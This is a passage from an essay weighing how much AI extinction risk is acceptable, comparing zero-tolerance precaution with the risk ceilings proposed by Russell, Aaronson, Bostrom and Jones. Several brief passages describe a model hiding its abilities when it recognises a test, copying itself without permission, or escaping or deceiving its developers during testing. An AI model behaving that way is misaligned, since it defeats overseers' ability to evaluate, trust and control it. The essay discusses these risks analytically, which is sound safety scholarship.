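*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two formal grounds for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Either could justify more caution about AI than a plain average would, but neither makes zero the only acceptable risk unless the extra weight is unlimited. Someone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 20%, and cautiously treats it as 20%, can still compare that figure with a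 ceiling on acceptable risk. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project altogether, arguing that no single decision rule captures precaution and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

Official versions of precaution also tend not to require zero risk. The European Commission (2000) adopted the principle while denying that it meant zero risk. A few laws set a zero standard, such as the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred cancer-causing food additives in the United States at any dose. Even Scher and colleagues use precaution in the moderate sense. They want conservative limits because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, but they also advise world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, which would be unnecessary if preventing extinction had lexical priority.

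### The line that is always postponed

A ceiling of zero on extinction risk avoids a problem with moderate precaution. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma to argue that each new AI system may add too little to the chance of extinction to call for precaution, while the whole series adds a great deal. Regulators who judge one system at a time will allow each of them, while regulators who judge the series will want to stop it. Vredenburgh sees nothing in the precautionary principle that settles which group is right. The question doesn't arise with a ceiling of zero, because if no single system may carry any risk, all of them together carry none.

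*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues from the same worry that people must draw the line immediately. Since repeated risks make extinction almost certain, people must stop accepting them at some point. If they promise to stop later, there will be another good reason to take a risk when that time comes, and they will postpone again. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 80 million, and a prize of a billion dollars would not improve it.

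The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays the same. If each risk is 2%, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98^35, or about 49%, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 13%. But the risks might shrink as developers learn more, and then the chance of surviving them all can be much higher. The table compares four series that all begin with a 2% risk.

| How the risk changes | Survive 35 risks | Survive 100 risks | Survive an endless series |
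|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| 2% divided by the number of the attempt (2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5% and so on) | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Halves each time | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The chance of surviving a series of risks is always at least 100% minus their sum. In the bottom row the risks add up to 4%, so the chance of survival stays at 96% or slightly above no matter how long the series continues. In the second row the risks shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Extinction is therefore certain in the end, although humanity would still have about a 75% chance of surviving the first million risks.

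Repeated risk therefore calls for a limit on the total. Someone could decide today that humanity will never accept more than a 4% total chance of extinction from AI, and refuse every further risk once developers have used that up. This sets the limit now, without postponing the decision. The LessWrong argument leaves out this policy and covers only two others, accepting no further risk and accepting risk until some unspecified later date.

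A limit on the total is hard to enforce. Nobody can measure how much of the 4% a new model uses, and a company with a model to release will always argue that some is left. The LessWrong author is right to worry that people can be talked into one more exception. This may justify a complete ban as a policy, in the way that an alcoholic may do better with no drinks than with a limit of two. But a ban adopted for this reason doesn't imply that every chance of extinction is unacceptable.

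The author also allows two exceptions. People may accept a risk from AI if AI reduces other extinction risks by at least as much, or if the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent Orwellian world dictatorship. The first exception narrows the rule so that it forbids only increases in the overall chance of extinction. Without it, the argument would also count against a halt, since any constant background risk eventually adds up to near-certain extinction too.

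### Risk on every side

Häggström compares releasing a model that has a 10^-30 chance of ending civilisation to crossing a street. Everyday movements can also end in global catastrophe, and his example is Sarajevo in 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to the First World War. A strict rule against every such chance would forbid people from leaving the house, and probably from staying home as well.

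A defender of the strict rule can answer that crossing the street is about as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. The driver who brakes for a pedestrian might have been on the way to start a war or to stop one, and the pedestrian can't tell which. Crossing therefore makes no expected difference to the chance of extinction, whereas building a superintelligence might raise it in ways that people can describe. This answers the objection about crossing the street, but the rule still forbids the model if it raises the risk by a net 10^-30, however many lives it would save.

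A halt carries some risk as well. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". A rule against every step that creates a risk would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each of these creates risks. He suggests that strong precaution seems usable only because people notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed benefits and tend to assume that nature is benign. The corresponding mistake about AI would be to assume that a world without superintelligence is safe from extinction.

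The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply to Sunstein that most versions of precaution apply only to severe harms, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The reply defends moderate precaution, but not a rule against any chance of extinction, because extinction is as severe as a harm can be and the rule ignores how large the chance is. If a halt leaves a tiny chance that everyone dies from an asteroid that a superintelligence would have deflected, the rule forbids the halt too.

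Leben extends the point into a case for building AI. He imagines two catastrophes, one in which AI destroys humanity and one in which humanity dies out because it never built the AI that would have saved it. He argues that if both are plausible and infinitely bad, they cancel out, and the decision rests only on AI's ordinary benefits. The cancellation is doubtful, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value, and a 10% chance of extinction is clearly worse than a 1% chance.

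Lexical priority more sensibly favours whichever option has the lower overall chance of extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks literal extinction from anything other than AI is extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. If that is right, and AI would add more risk than it removes, lexical priority favours a halt.

But someone who reasons like this has given up zero tolerance and is trying to minimise risk. If extinction were 6% likely without superintelligence and 5% likely with it, minimising risk would mean building it. The case for a halt then depends on comparing two uncertain probabilities, which the strict argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

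Minimising the chance of extinction also lets trivial differences in that chance outweigh everything else. Suppose a new AI system would end malaria but raise the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Anyone who gives preventing extinction lexical priority must reject it. Governments would also have to move money from hospitals to asteroid defence for as long as each extra dollar lowered the chance of extinction at all.

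One response is to ignore differences in extinction risk below some threshold. That allows the malaria cure, but it means accepting some risk above zero, and it again lets many small steps add up to a large risk. The other response is to accept that malaria's victims must go on dying. This is consistent but hard to believe, and it conflicts with the everyday comparisons that make zero tolerance attractive. People who would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing regularly board planes with a much smaller chance.

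### Pascal's wager

Critics often compare worries about extinction to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Belief costs some worldly pleasure but might bring infinite happiness, so any chance above zero that God exists is enough to justify it. Leben lists several standard objections, including that it isn't clear what an infinite gain would be, and that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish people for choosing Pascal's religion. Critics say advocates of a halt reason as Pascal did, multiplying a remote possibility by an enormous loss and demanding that avoiding it take priority over everything else.

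This is a fair description of Schell's infinity and of the strict zero-tolerance argument, since both ignore the size of the probability.

The charge is strongest when the probability is tiny. For an event that has never happened, nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion danger from a one-in-a-trillion danger, so the expected loss is a guess multiplied by a huge number. Opposite possibilities also become equally credible, as with Pascal's many gods. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a model kills everyone is no easier to defend than a one-in-a-trillion chance that it saves everyone from something else. Häggström points out that, on some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. If a chance that small were enough to forbid an action, nobody could even cross a street. He is wary of relying on such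 multiplication alone even when the chance is one in a million. There is no exact point at which a probability becomes too small for this reasoning, but 10% is far larger than the probabilities that cause these problems.

Scher and colleagues can reject a 10% chance of extinction without a theory of infinite loss, just as a patient can take a 10% chance of dying in surgery seriously without one. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million, not counting anyone yet to be born.

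An argument can be Pascalian even when the chance of extinction is 10%, if it depends on the trillions of people who might live in the future. The remote possibility is then that those people will ever exist, and a high chance of extinction soon makes that less likely. Advocates who count only the people alive today avoid this problem.

Pointing to the 10% estimate defends the high-probability and low-ceiling arguments, which depend on the size of the probability, but not the strict argument. If better evidence cut the estimate to one in a trillion, someone who had cited the 10% could stop asking for a halt, but a believer in zero tolerance could not. Leben tries to repair the Pascalian argument by adding a plausibility threshold, so that AI counts as a threat and the collider's black hole may not. This removes the most absurd cases, but it also permits any extinction risk below the threshold.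 Above the threshold the loss is still infinite, so the repaired argument gives no reason to prefer a 1% chance of extinction to a 50% chance.

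## A low but positive ceiling

A ceiling just above zero avoids these difficulties. Someone who would accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction can cross the street, release Häggström's model with its 10^-30 chance of disaster, and change course when better evidence arrives. They don't have to treat extinction as an infinite loss. Someone arguing for a halt then has to show that the probability of extinction is clearly above the ceiling, but not that it is high.

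### Russell's ceiling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, bases his ceiling on the risk people accept from nuclear power. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as reasoning that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, then the acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The New World's *Germansplaining*, a column about a talk Russell gave in Munich, gives the accepted meltdown rate as one in a million a year. One in ten million is the better-attested figure, because Whitworth quotes Russell directly and the column paraphrases him. Both versions arrive at one in 100 million for extinction, so the discrepancy matters little.

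The step from meltdown to extinction is a rough judgement. If a meltdown would kill 10,000 people and has a one in ten million chance of happening each year, it causes an average of a thousandth of a death per year. In a population of eight billion, extinction would cause as few expected deaths only if its yearly probability were about one in eight trillion. Russell's ceiling is 80,000 times higher, which works out to 80 expected deaths a year. He seems to be asking only for what any reasonable person would grant, that the limit for extinction should be at least ten times stricter than the limit for a meltdown.

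He then compares this ceiling with what the heads of AI companies say. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell puts their estimates of the extinction risk at 10, 20, 25 or even 50%. The Munich column divides one in ten by one in 100 million and concludes that AI is too dangerous by a factor of ten million. But if the ceiling is a yearly rate, like the meltdown figure it comes from, the 10% has to become a yearly rate too. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, and

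1% ÷ 0.000001% = 1,000,000.

A 1% annual risk is a million times a ceiling of one in 100 million, and ten million times a ceiling of one in a billion. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Under the looser ceiling, that corresponds to a risk of 0.1% to 1% a year. These figures concern the AI that companies are trying to build, not today's chatbots.

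Some of the company heads were talking about catastrophes that people could survive. If extinction accounts for only a tenth of the 10%, the factor falls to about 100,000. Forecasters give lower estimates than the company heads, but these are still far above Russell's ceiling. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, with AI contributing about three percentage points. That is roughly 0.04% a year from AI, or 40,000 times the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner also report that Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about AI doom, puts the risk below 0.01%. Even a total risk of 0.01% over a century would be 100 times the ceiling.

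A critic could reasonably say that last result suggests the ceiling is too strict, since actual rules for reactors are looser than Russell's figures. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that American regulators require designers to show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. That limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the two meltdown rates. One in ten million is closer to the rate at which the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, starts calling a failure "incredible". But correcting for this would still not bring AI development under the ceiling. If the ceiling for extinction is ten times stricter than the actual American rule, it is one in 100,000 a year, and a 1% yearly risk is a thousand times higher.

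Russell does not always accept even a risk of one in 100 million. When Handelsblatt (2026) asked him about European regulation, he said that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be "null", the German for zero. He also tells Whitworth that superintelligence is like an aeroplane that takes off with everyone aboard and never lands, and that people must be "absolutely sure" before boarding. Taken literally, these remarks mean that he would accept no risk at all. It seems fairer to rely on his figures, because he calculates a ratio between the risk and an acceptable limit, which requires a limit above zero.

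### The atmosphere in 1945

Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, also had to decide whether to risk everyone's life. Some worried that the first test might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that most of the physicists thought this very unlikely, but that the stakes were high enough for three of them to look into it more closely. Emil Konopinski and his colleagues agreed in their report that ignition was very unlikely, but in its last sentence they called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

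The project tested the bomb in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. The report is dated 1946, so nobody read that version before the test, but its authors evidently still saw gaps in the argument a year later. Häggström finds similar wording in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model even though the report judged it "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research.

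This story is often told with a figure from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths. But the figure is weak evidence of what anyone in 1945 thought acceptable. It comes from Buck's account of a conversation long after the event, and the Konopinski report contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, later insisted that the physicists had found ignition to be impossible rather than improbable.

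The episode shows that serious people once treated a very small chance of extinction as a possible reason to stop a project they considered vital to winning a war. It is less helpful as a model for assessing AI. Physicists could work out whether air can burn in this way by calculating how fast a nuclear reaction releases energy and how fast the energy escapes, but no comparable calculation exists for what a superintelligence would do.

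### The Faust parameter

In 2023, Scott Aaronson set his "Faust parameter" at 2%, a far higher ceiling than Russell's. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that many other dangers could wipe out humanity even if nobody builds advanced AI, and the hope that AI would save humanity from them is worth a 2% risk.

Metaculus forecasters put the extinction risk from everything other than AI at about two percentage points by 2100, which allows a rough test of Aaronson's ceiling. If AI eliminated all of that risk, accepting a 2% chance of extinction from AI would just break even. On these figures, the ceiling is justified only if AI would eliminate all of the other risk or bring other benefits worth some risk. The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the other dangers. Growiec and Prettner cite his 2020 estimate of one in six for the total risk, with about ten points of it from AI.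 That leaves nearly seven points for everything else, which makes Aaronson's ceiling look cautious.

Aaronson has since become more worried, though he has not announced a new ceiling. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post that shares its title with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he recalls that around 2008 he considered such fears comically premature. He now thinks that governments need to be more cautious and that citizens should press them if they aren't. He remains much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He isn't sure that an AI's goals are as independent of its intelligence as they claim, and he suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to cover the planet with tiny self-copying machines. In the comments he calls for more regulation for safety and transparency and more research on alignment, which falls well short of a halt. A 2%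 ceiling is compatible with both his earlier view and his current one.

This table compares the ceilings with a 10% extinction risk over ten years.

| Ceiling | Risk it allows over ten years | How far a 10% risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, stricter figure: one in a billion a year | One in 100 million | 10 million times |
| Russell, looser figure: one in 100 million a year | One in 10 million | 1 million times |
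| Figure attributed to Compton: three in a million in total | Three in a million | 33,000 times |
| Ten times stricter than the American core-damage rule | One in 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| Aaronson: 2% in total | 2% | 5 times |

With a ceiling of 2%, the case for a halt depends heavily on the estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks 10% is six times too high should let development continue. With Russell's ceiling, the estimate could be six thousand times too high and the case for a halt would still hold. But Russell has to defend a much stricter limit, so most of the argument is then about how much danger people should accept rather than how dangerous AI is.

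### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his 2025 paper with a family in the back of a taxi. The bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane person would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

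He lists three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than he suggests. A passenger with 40 years left would give up nearly five months of life, on average, to save five minutes. The jump would be worthwhile only if the chance of a crash were below about one in four million. If the driver were rushing a dying passenger to hospital, a 1% risk might be reasonable. Likewise, people might accept a 1% risk from AI if they expected it to give each of them more than five extra months of life. AI puts two billion times as many people at risk as the taxi does, but it would also benefit roughly two billion times as many.

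Häggström's comparison still holds for a single product. GPT-5 could offer its users only an improvement on the previous model, and any benefits of superintelligence would come later. A company that justifies each release by the cures and wealth that superintelligence might bring counts the same benefits every time.

Häggström considers a single release with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. He is wary of Pascalian arithmetic, so he does not call the release wrong on that basis alone, and he declines to say how large the benefits would have to be. If better medical advice from the model saved more than 8,000 lives, a simple count of expected deaths would favour releasing it.

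Counting future generations would make the calculation far more lopsided. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström has some sympathy for this way of counting but now considers it an impractical detour. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now, because he thinks AI might kill everyone by 2030.

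He does not give his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Because he knows that others dispute this estimate, he places the burden of proof on developers, who should convincingly demonstrate that a model's risk is small before they release it. Russell (2023) asked for the same thing in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, for a US Senate forum, arguing that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do.

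Placing the burden of proof on developers matters a great deal to the argument. Otherwise, someone who wants a halt must show that the risk is above the ceiling, and a sceptic can reply that the estimates are guesswork. If developers must instead show that the risk is below the ceiling, relying on guesswork weakens their case. The rule does need some restriction, or inventors of ordinary products such as toasters would also have to prove that their products won't cause human extinction. Warnings from the heads of AI companies are a good reason to treat AI differently from such products.

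### Risk without consent

Aaronson calls his parameter a matter of individual judgement, which is fine for a risk he takes alone. But AI developers take the risk for everybody, including people whose ceilings are far below 2%. If each company applies its own ceiling, the companies most willing to gamble will be the ones that go ahead. A lower ceiling is one way to protect people who never agreed to the risk.

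Doctors ask each patient to consent to a risk. Häggström doubts that the same rule can govern large engineering projects, because any one person could block them. But according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, people without a veto have not given informed consent. Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He sees nothing like this at present. He adds that even a successful superintelligence would transform work and society so thoroughly that companies should have to ask for consent first.

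The consent argument supports a democratic decision more directly than it supports any particular number. If informed voters chose to accept a 5% risk, much of the objection would disappear, although one country's voters cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Until such a vote, the argument favours a ceiling so low that hardly anyone would object to it, which is probably true of one in 100 million but not of 2%.

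### Whether nuclear limits carry over

Limits on reactor accidents come from a long effort to answer "How safe is safe enough?" *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this work to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the mathematical analysis of nuclear risks. Specialists now separate individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. About one person in 7,000 dies on the world's roads each year, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would add almost nothing to anyone's individual risk. Russell's ceiling therefore makes sense only if everyone dying together is much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

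Most people probably believe this, for reasons like Schell's. But nuclear regulators did not have extinction in mind, and their limits also reflect the fact that other power stations can produce electricity too, so a strict limit sacrifices relatively little. The promised benefits of superintelligence have no such substitute. If they are real, they should raise the acceptable risk, which in some economic models is tens of percent.

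Russell answers that people can have many of the benefits without the risk. He tells Handelsblatt that perhaps the most important AI result of recent years was the prediction of protein structures, which won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and came from specialised systems. He also questions how good life with a safe superintelligence would be. He tells Whitworth that he keeps asking people how such a society might work, and why anyone in it would go to school or get out of bed, and that nobody can say. The reply about specialised systems is convincing for protein structures but harder to assess for benefits that no AI has yet produced, such as a cure for ageing.

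Russell also compares AI to medicines, whose acceptable risk depends on their benefits. Regulators approve medicines that kill some patients because the medicines help many more, and a dying patient may take a drug that would be unacceptable as a headache pill. If AI were treated like a medicine, its risks would be weighed against its benefits instead of being held to the tiny, almost fixed limit that the reactor comparison suggests.

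Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects to the nuclear comparison on different grounds. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, calls the extinction risk hypothetical and unproven, and criticises the idea that general AI was about to emerge from models like ChatGPT. AI has become much more capable since then, but there is still no accident record from which to calculate a rate of extinction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* adds that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI, which lets developers invent thresholds that nobody can verify. The public has not agreed to Russell's figure either. He seems to accept this, since NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm.

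### Proving a risk of one in 100 million

A developer cannot establish such a low risk by trial and error. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million, people would need about 300 million years without a catastrophe. Reactor engineers instead measure how often pumps and valves fail, work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident, and calculate the chance of each. Nobody can do this with a neural network whose parts have no known function.

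Companies instead test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Häggström argues that these tests cannot provide the proof he asks for. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and users of GPT-4 kept finding new abilities for months after its release. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do. Developers would then need to know that the model is honest before they could trust the tests, but its honesty is part of what they are trying to find out.

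A mathematical proof would be better, but a proof can contain a mistake, or its assumptions might not hold in the real world. Suppose a developer has an argument that its system is perfectly safe, and the extinction risk is 10% if the argument contains a mistake. To bring the total risk below one in 100 million, the chance of a mistake must be less than one in ten million. Few arguments about complicated machines deserve that much trust, and the Konopinski report ends with the same worry about a much simpler system. With Aaronson's ceiling of 2%, the developer could tolerate a 20% chance of a mistake.

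The companies are far from meeting either standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and a developer can hardly show that its risk is below a ceiling it has not defined. Many of their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

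### Whether the standard amounts to a ban

Companies complain that nobody could comply with a rule requiring high confidence in a system's safety. In a talk, Russell (2024, in *AI*) replied with a parable in which the aviation industry gives up on machines after the Wright brothers' first flight and breeds larger and larger birds to carry passengers. When the breeders ask for a safety certificate, the regulator points out that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the sea. The breeders cannot prove that their birds are safe, but the problem is with the birds rather than the rule. Russell argues that AI companies have likewise chosen a technology about which nobody can make confident statements, and that this is "not the human race's problem".

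On this view, the standard bans one way of building AI but leaves open others that Russell describes. One is a machine that must serve people's interests but is uncertain what those interests are, which gives it a reason to ask, to leave most things alone and to let people switch it off. Another is a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof, so it can be useful but cannot lie. Computer chips could also be designed to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Russell told Handelsblatt that the 2025 letter against superintelligence did not demand a ban, because the prohibition it asks for is conditional.

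The parable works because everyone knows that aeroplanes succeeded. Russell's alternatives have no comparable record of success. In 2024 his most advanced example was an assistant that helps people build things in the video game Minecraft, and he admitted that he could not yet offer a replacement for ChatGPT or Gemini. The standard will amount to a delay if one of his designs works for superintelligence, and to a permanent ban if none does. Whitworth reports that Russell, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks that a safe path exists, but that it is long, narrow and difficult, and that companies are not following it.

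The rules Russell proposes also don't guarantee that a system would meet his ceiling. Because "safe" is too vague to prove, he wants developers to show that their systems will never cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists to make biological weapons. A developer might manage this for a few well-defined kinds of behaviour. But Russell told the Senate that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for safety, so a system could satisfy all of them and still carry an extinction risk far above one in 100 million. He also told Handelsblatt that a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level, and the red lines alone don't meet that test. A regulator enforcing his ceiling would have to keep superintelligence off the market even after a developer had proved that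 it would never cross any of them.

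## The case for accepting a substantial risk

Bostrom argues that everyone alive today is roughly like a dying patient offered a dangerous treatment, because ageing will kill them within decades unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could bring that improvement, people have a reason to accept a much higher chance of extinction than Russell's one in 100 million or even Aaronson's 2%.

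### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

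(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is the same comparison of two futures that Jones makes, with years of life as the measure of value.

The ceiling on acceptable risk stays high even if the gain is much smaller. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the ceiling would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

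Yampolskiy and Russell have both compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison. A patient with severe coronary disease might live for several months without an operation, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher chance of death on the operating table, but success brings many more years. Unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, a patient who declines surgery soon dies. Bostrom makes the same point about humanity by reversing Yudkowsky and Soares's title to "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people already die every day.

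His daily figure comes to 62 million deaths a year. At that rate, ordinary causes kill as many people in about 15 months as the expected number killed by a 1% chance of extinction. If a successful superintelligence would quickly prevent most deaths from ordinary causes, a long halt would result in a very large number of preventable deaths.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In some of his later models, Bostrom discounts future years by 3% for each year of delay. At that rate, 40 more years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 more years only about 33, so the ceiling falls to 44%.

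He also notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life if tails meant immediate death, which suggests that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. If we allow for this using a typical figure from health economics, without discounting, the ceiling falls only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40. Both adjustments leave a ceiling of tens of percent, as long as superintelligence would extend life this much and nothing else would.

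### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model the extinction probability falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more expected life than the year's deaths would cost. He expresses the answer as a length of delay, but it can be rearranged into a ceiling. People should launch once the extinction probability has fallen to

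(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the rate with it (0.07%) and r is the rate at which research reduces the danger. If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the ceiling is 97% again. The table shows what the formula gives if research does help.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch once it reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
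|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

So the highest acceptable risk is 97% only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about living as long as possible should not launch while it is above 19%.

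The wait is longest when the initial danger is high and progress on safety is fairly slow. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Discounting future years usually lengthens the wait, and so does a medical breakthrough. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years would today. The wait is shorter if life after the launch would be much better, or if weaker AI systems are making the world more dangerous in the meantime. It is also shorter if policy gives extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor, since they have less to lose and some of them cannot wait.

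Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using the system widely. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would do nearly the opposite, stopping development well before such a system exists. The disagreement is about whether developers can study a superintelligence safely before they release it. If it could escape or deceive them during the tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the pause would come too late.

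Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". One of his tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but its figures are acceptable only by the standard he has chosen. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only effects on people who exist now or will exist whichever option is chosen. Of these, he counts only people alive today. He leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work.

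### Jones's two models

Jones considers possible gains in both wealth and years of life. His two models are easy to confuse because both happen to give a figure of about one in three.

In the first, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year people use it. Jones asks when they should switch it off. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below 10, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. On one common assumption about the value of wealth, it reaches 10 after 40 years, so people should stop using AI then. They would be consuming 55 times as much as today, and the total risk of extinction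 over those years would have been about 33%.

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the limit is 5. The multiple is already 6, so people should never start using AI, whereas at 1% they should use it for 40 years.

The second model is a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. Jones (2025) calls this "the Oppenheimer Question" in the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. On the same assumption about wealth, the ceiling on acceptable risk is about 35% in the paper and 33% in the slides. If extra wealth loses its value faster, the ceiling is 4.9% or 1.9%, which Jones rounds to "2% or less" in the slides.

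### Why the value of extra wealth matters so much

Economists use the word utility for how good a life is to the person living it. Extra money adds less utility to a rich person's life than to a poor person's, and the coefficient of risk aversion describes how quickly the added utility falls as a person gets richer. With a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The table below shows the utility of one year in Jones's models, where death counts as 0 and a year of average American life as 6.

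| Yearly consumption | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

A rich enough future is worth almost any gamble if utility is logarithmic. But with a coefficient of 2, infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that improvement anyway, so the gamble makes sense only if the danger is small. Jones explains in his slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people who already live well would like more years of life.

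If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy in his model rises from 100 years to 200. This greatly changes the maximum extinction risks worth accepting in the single gamble.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

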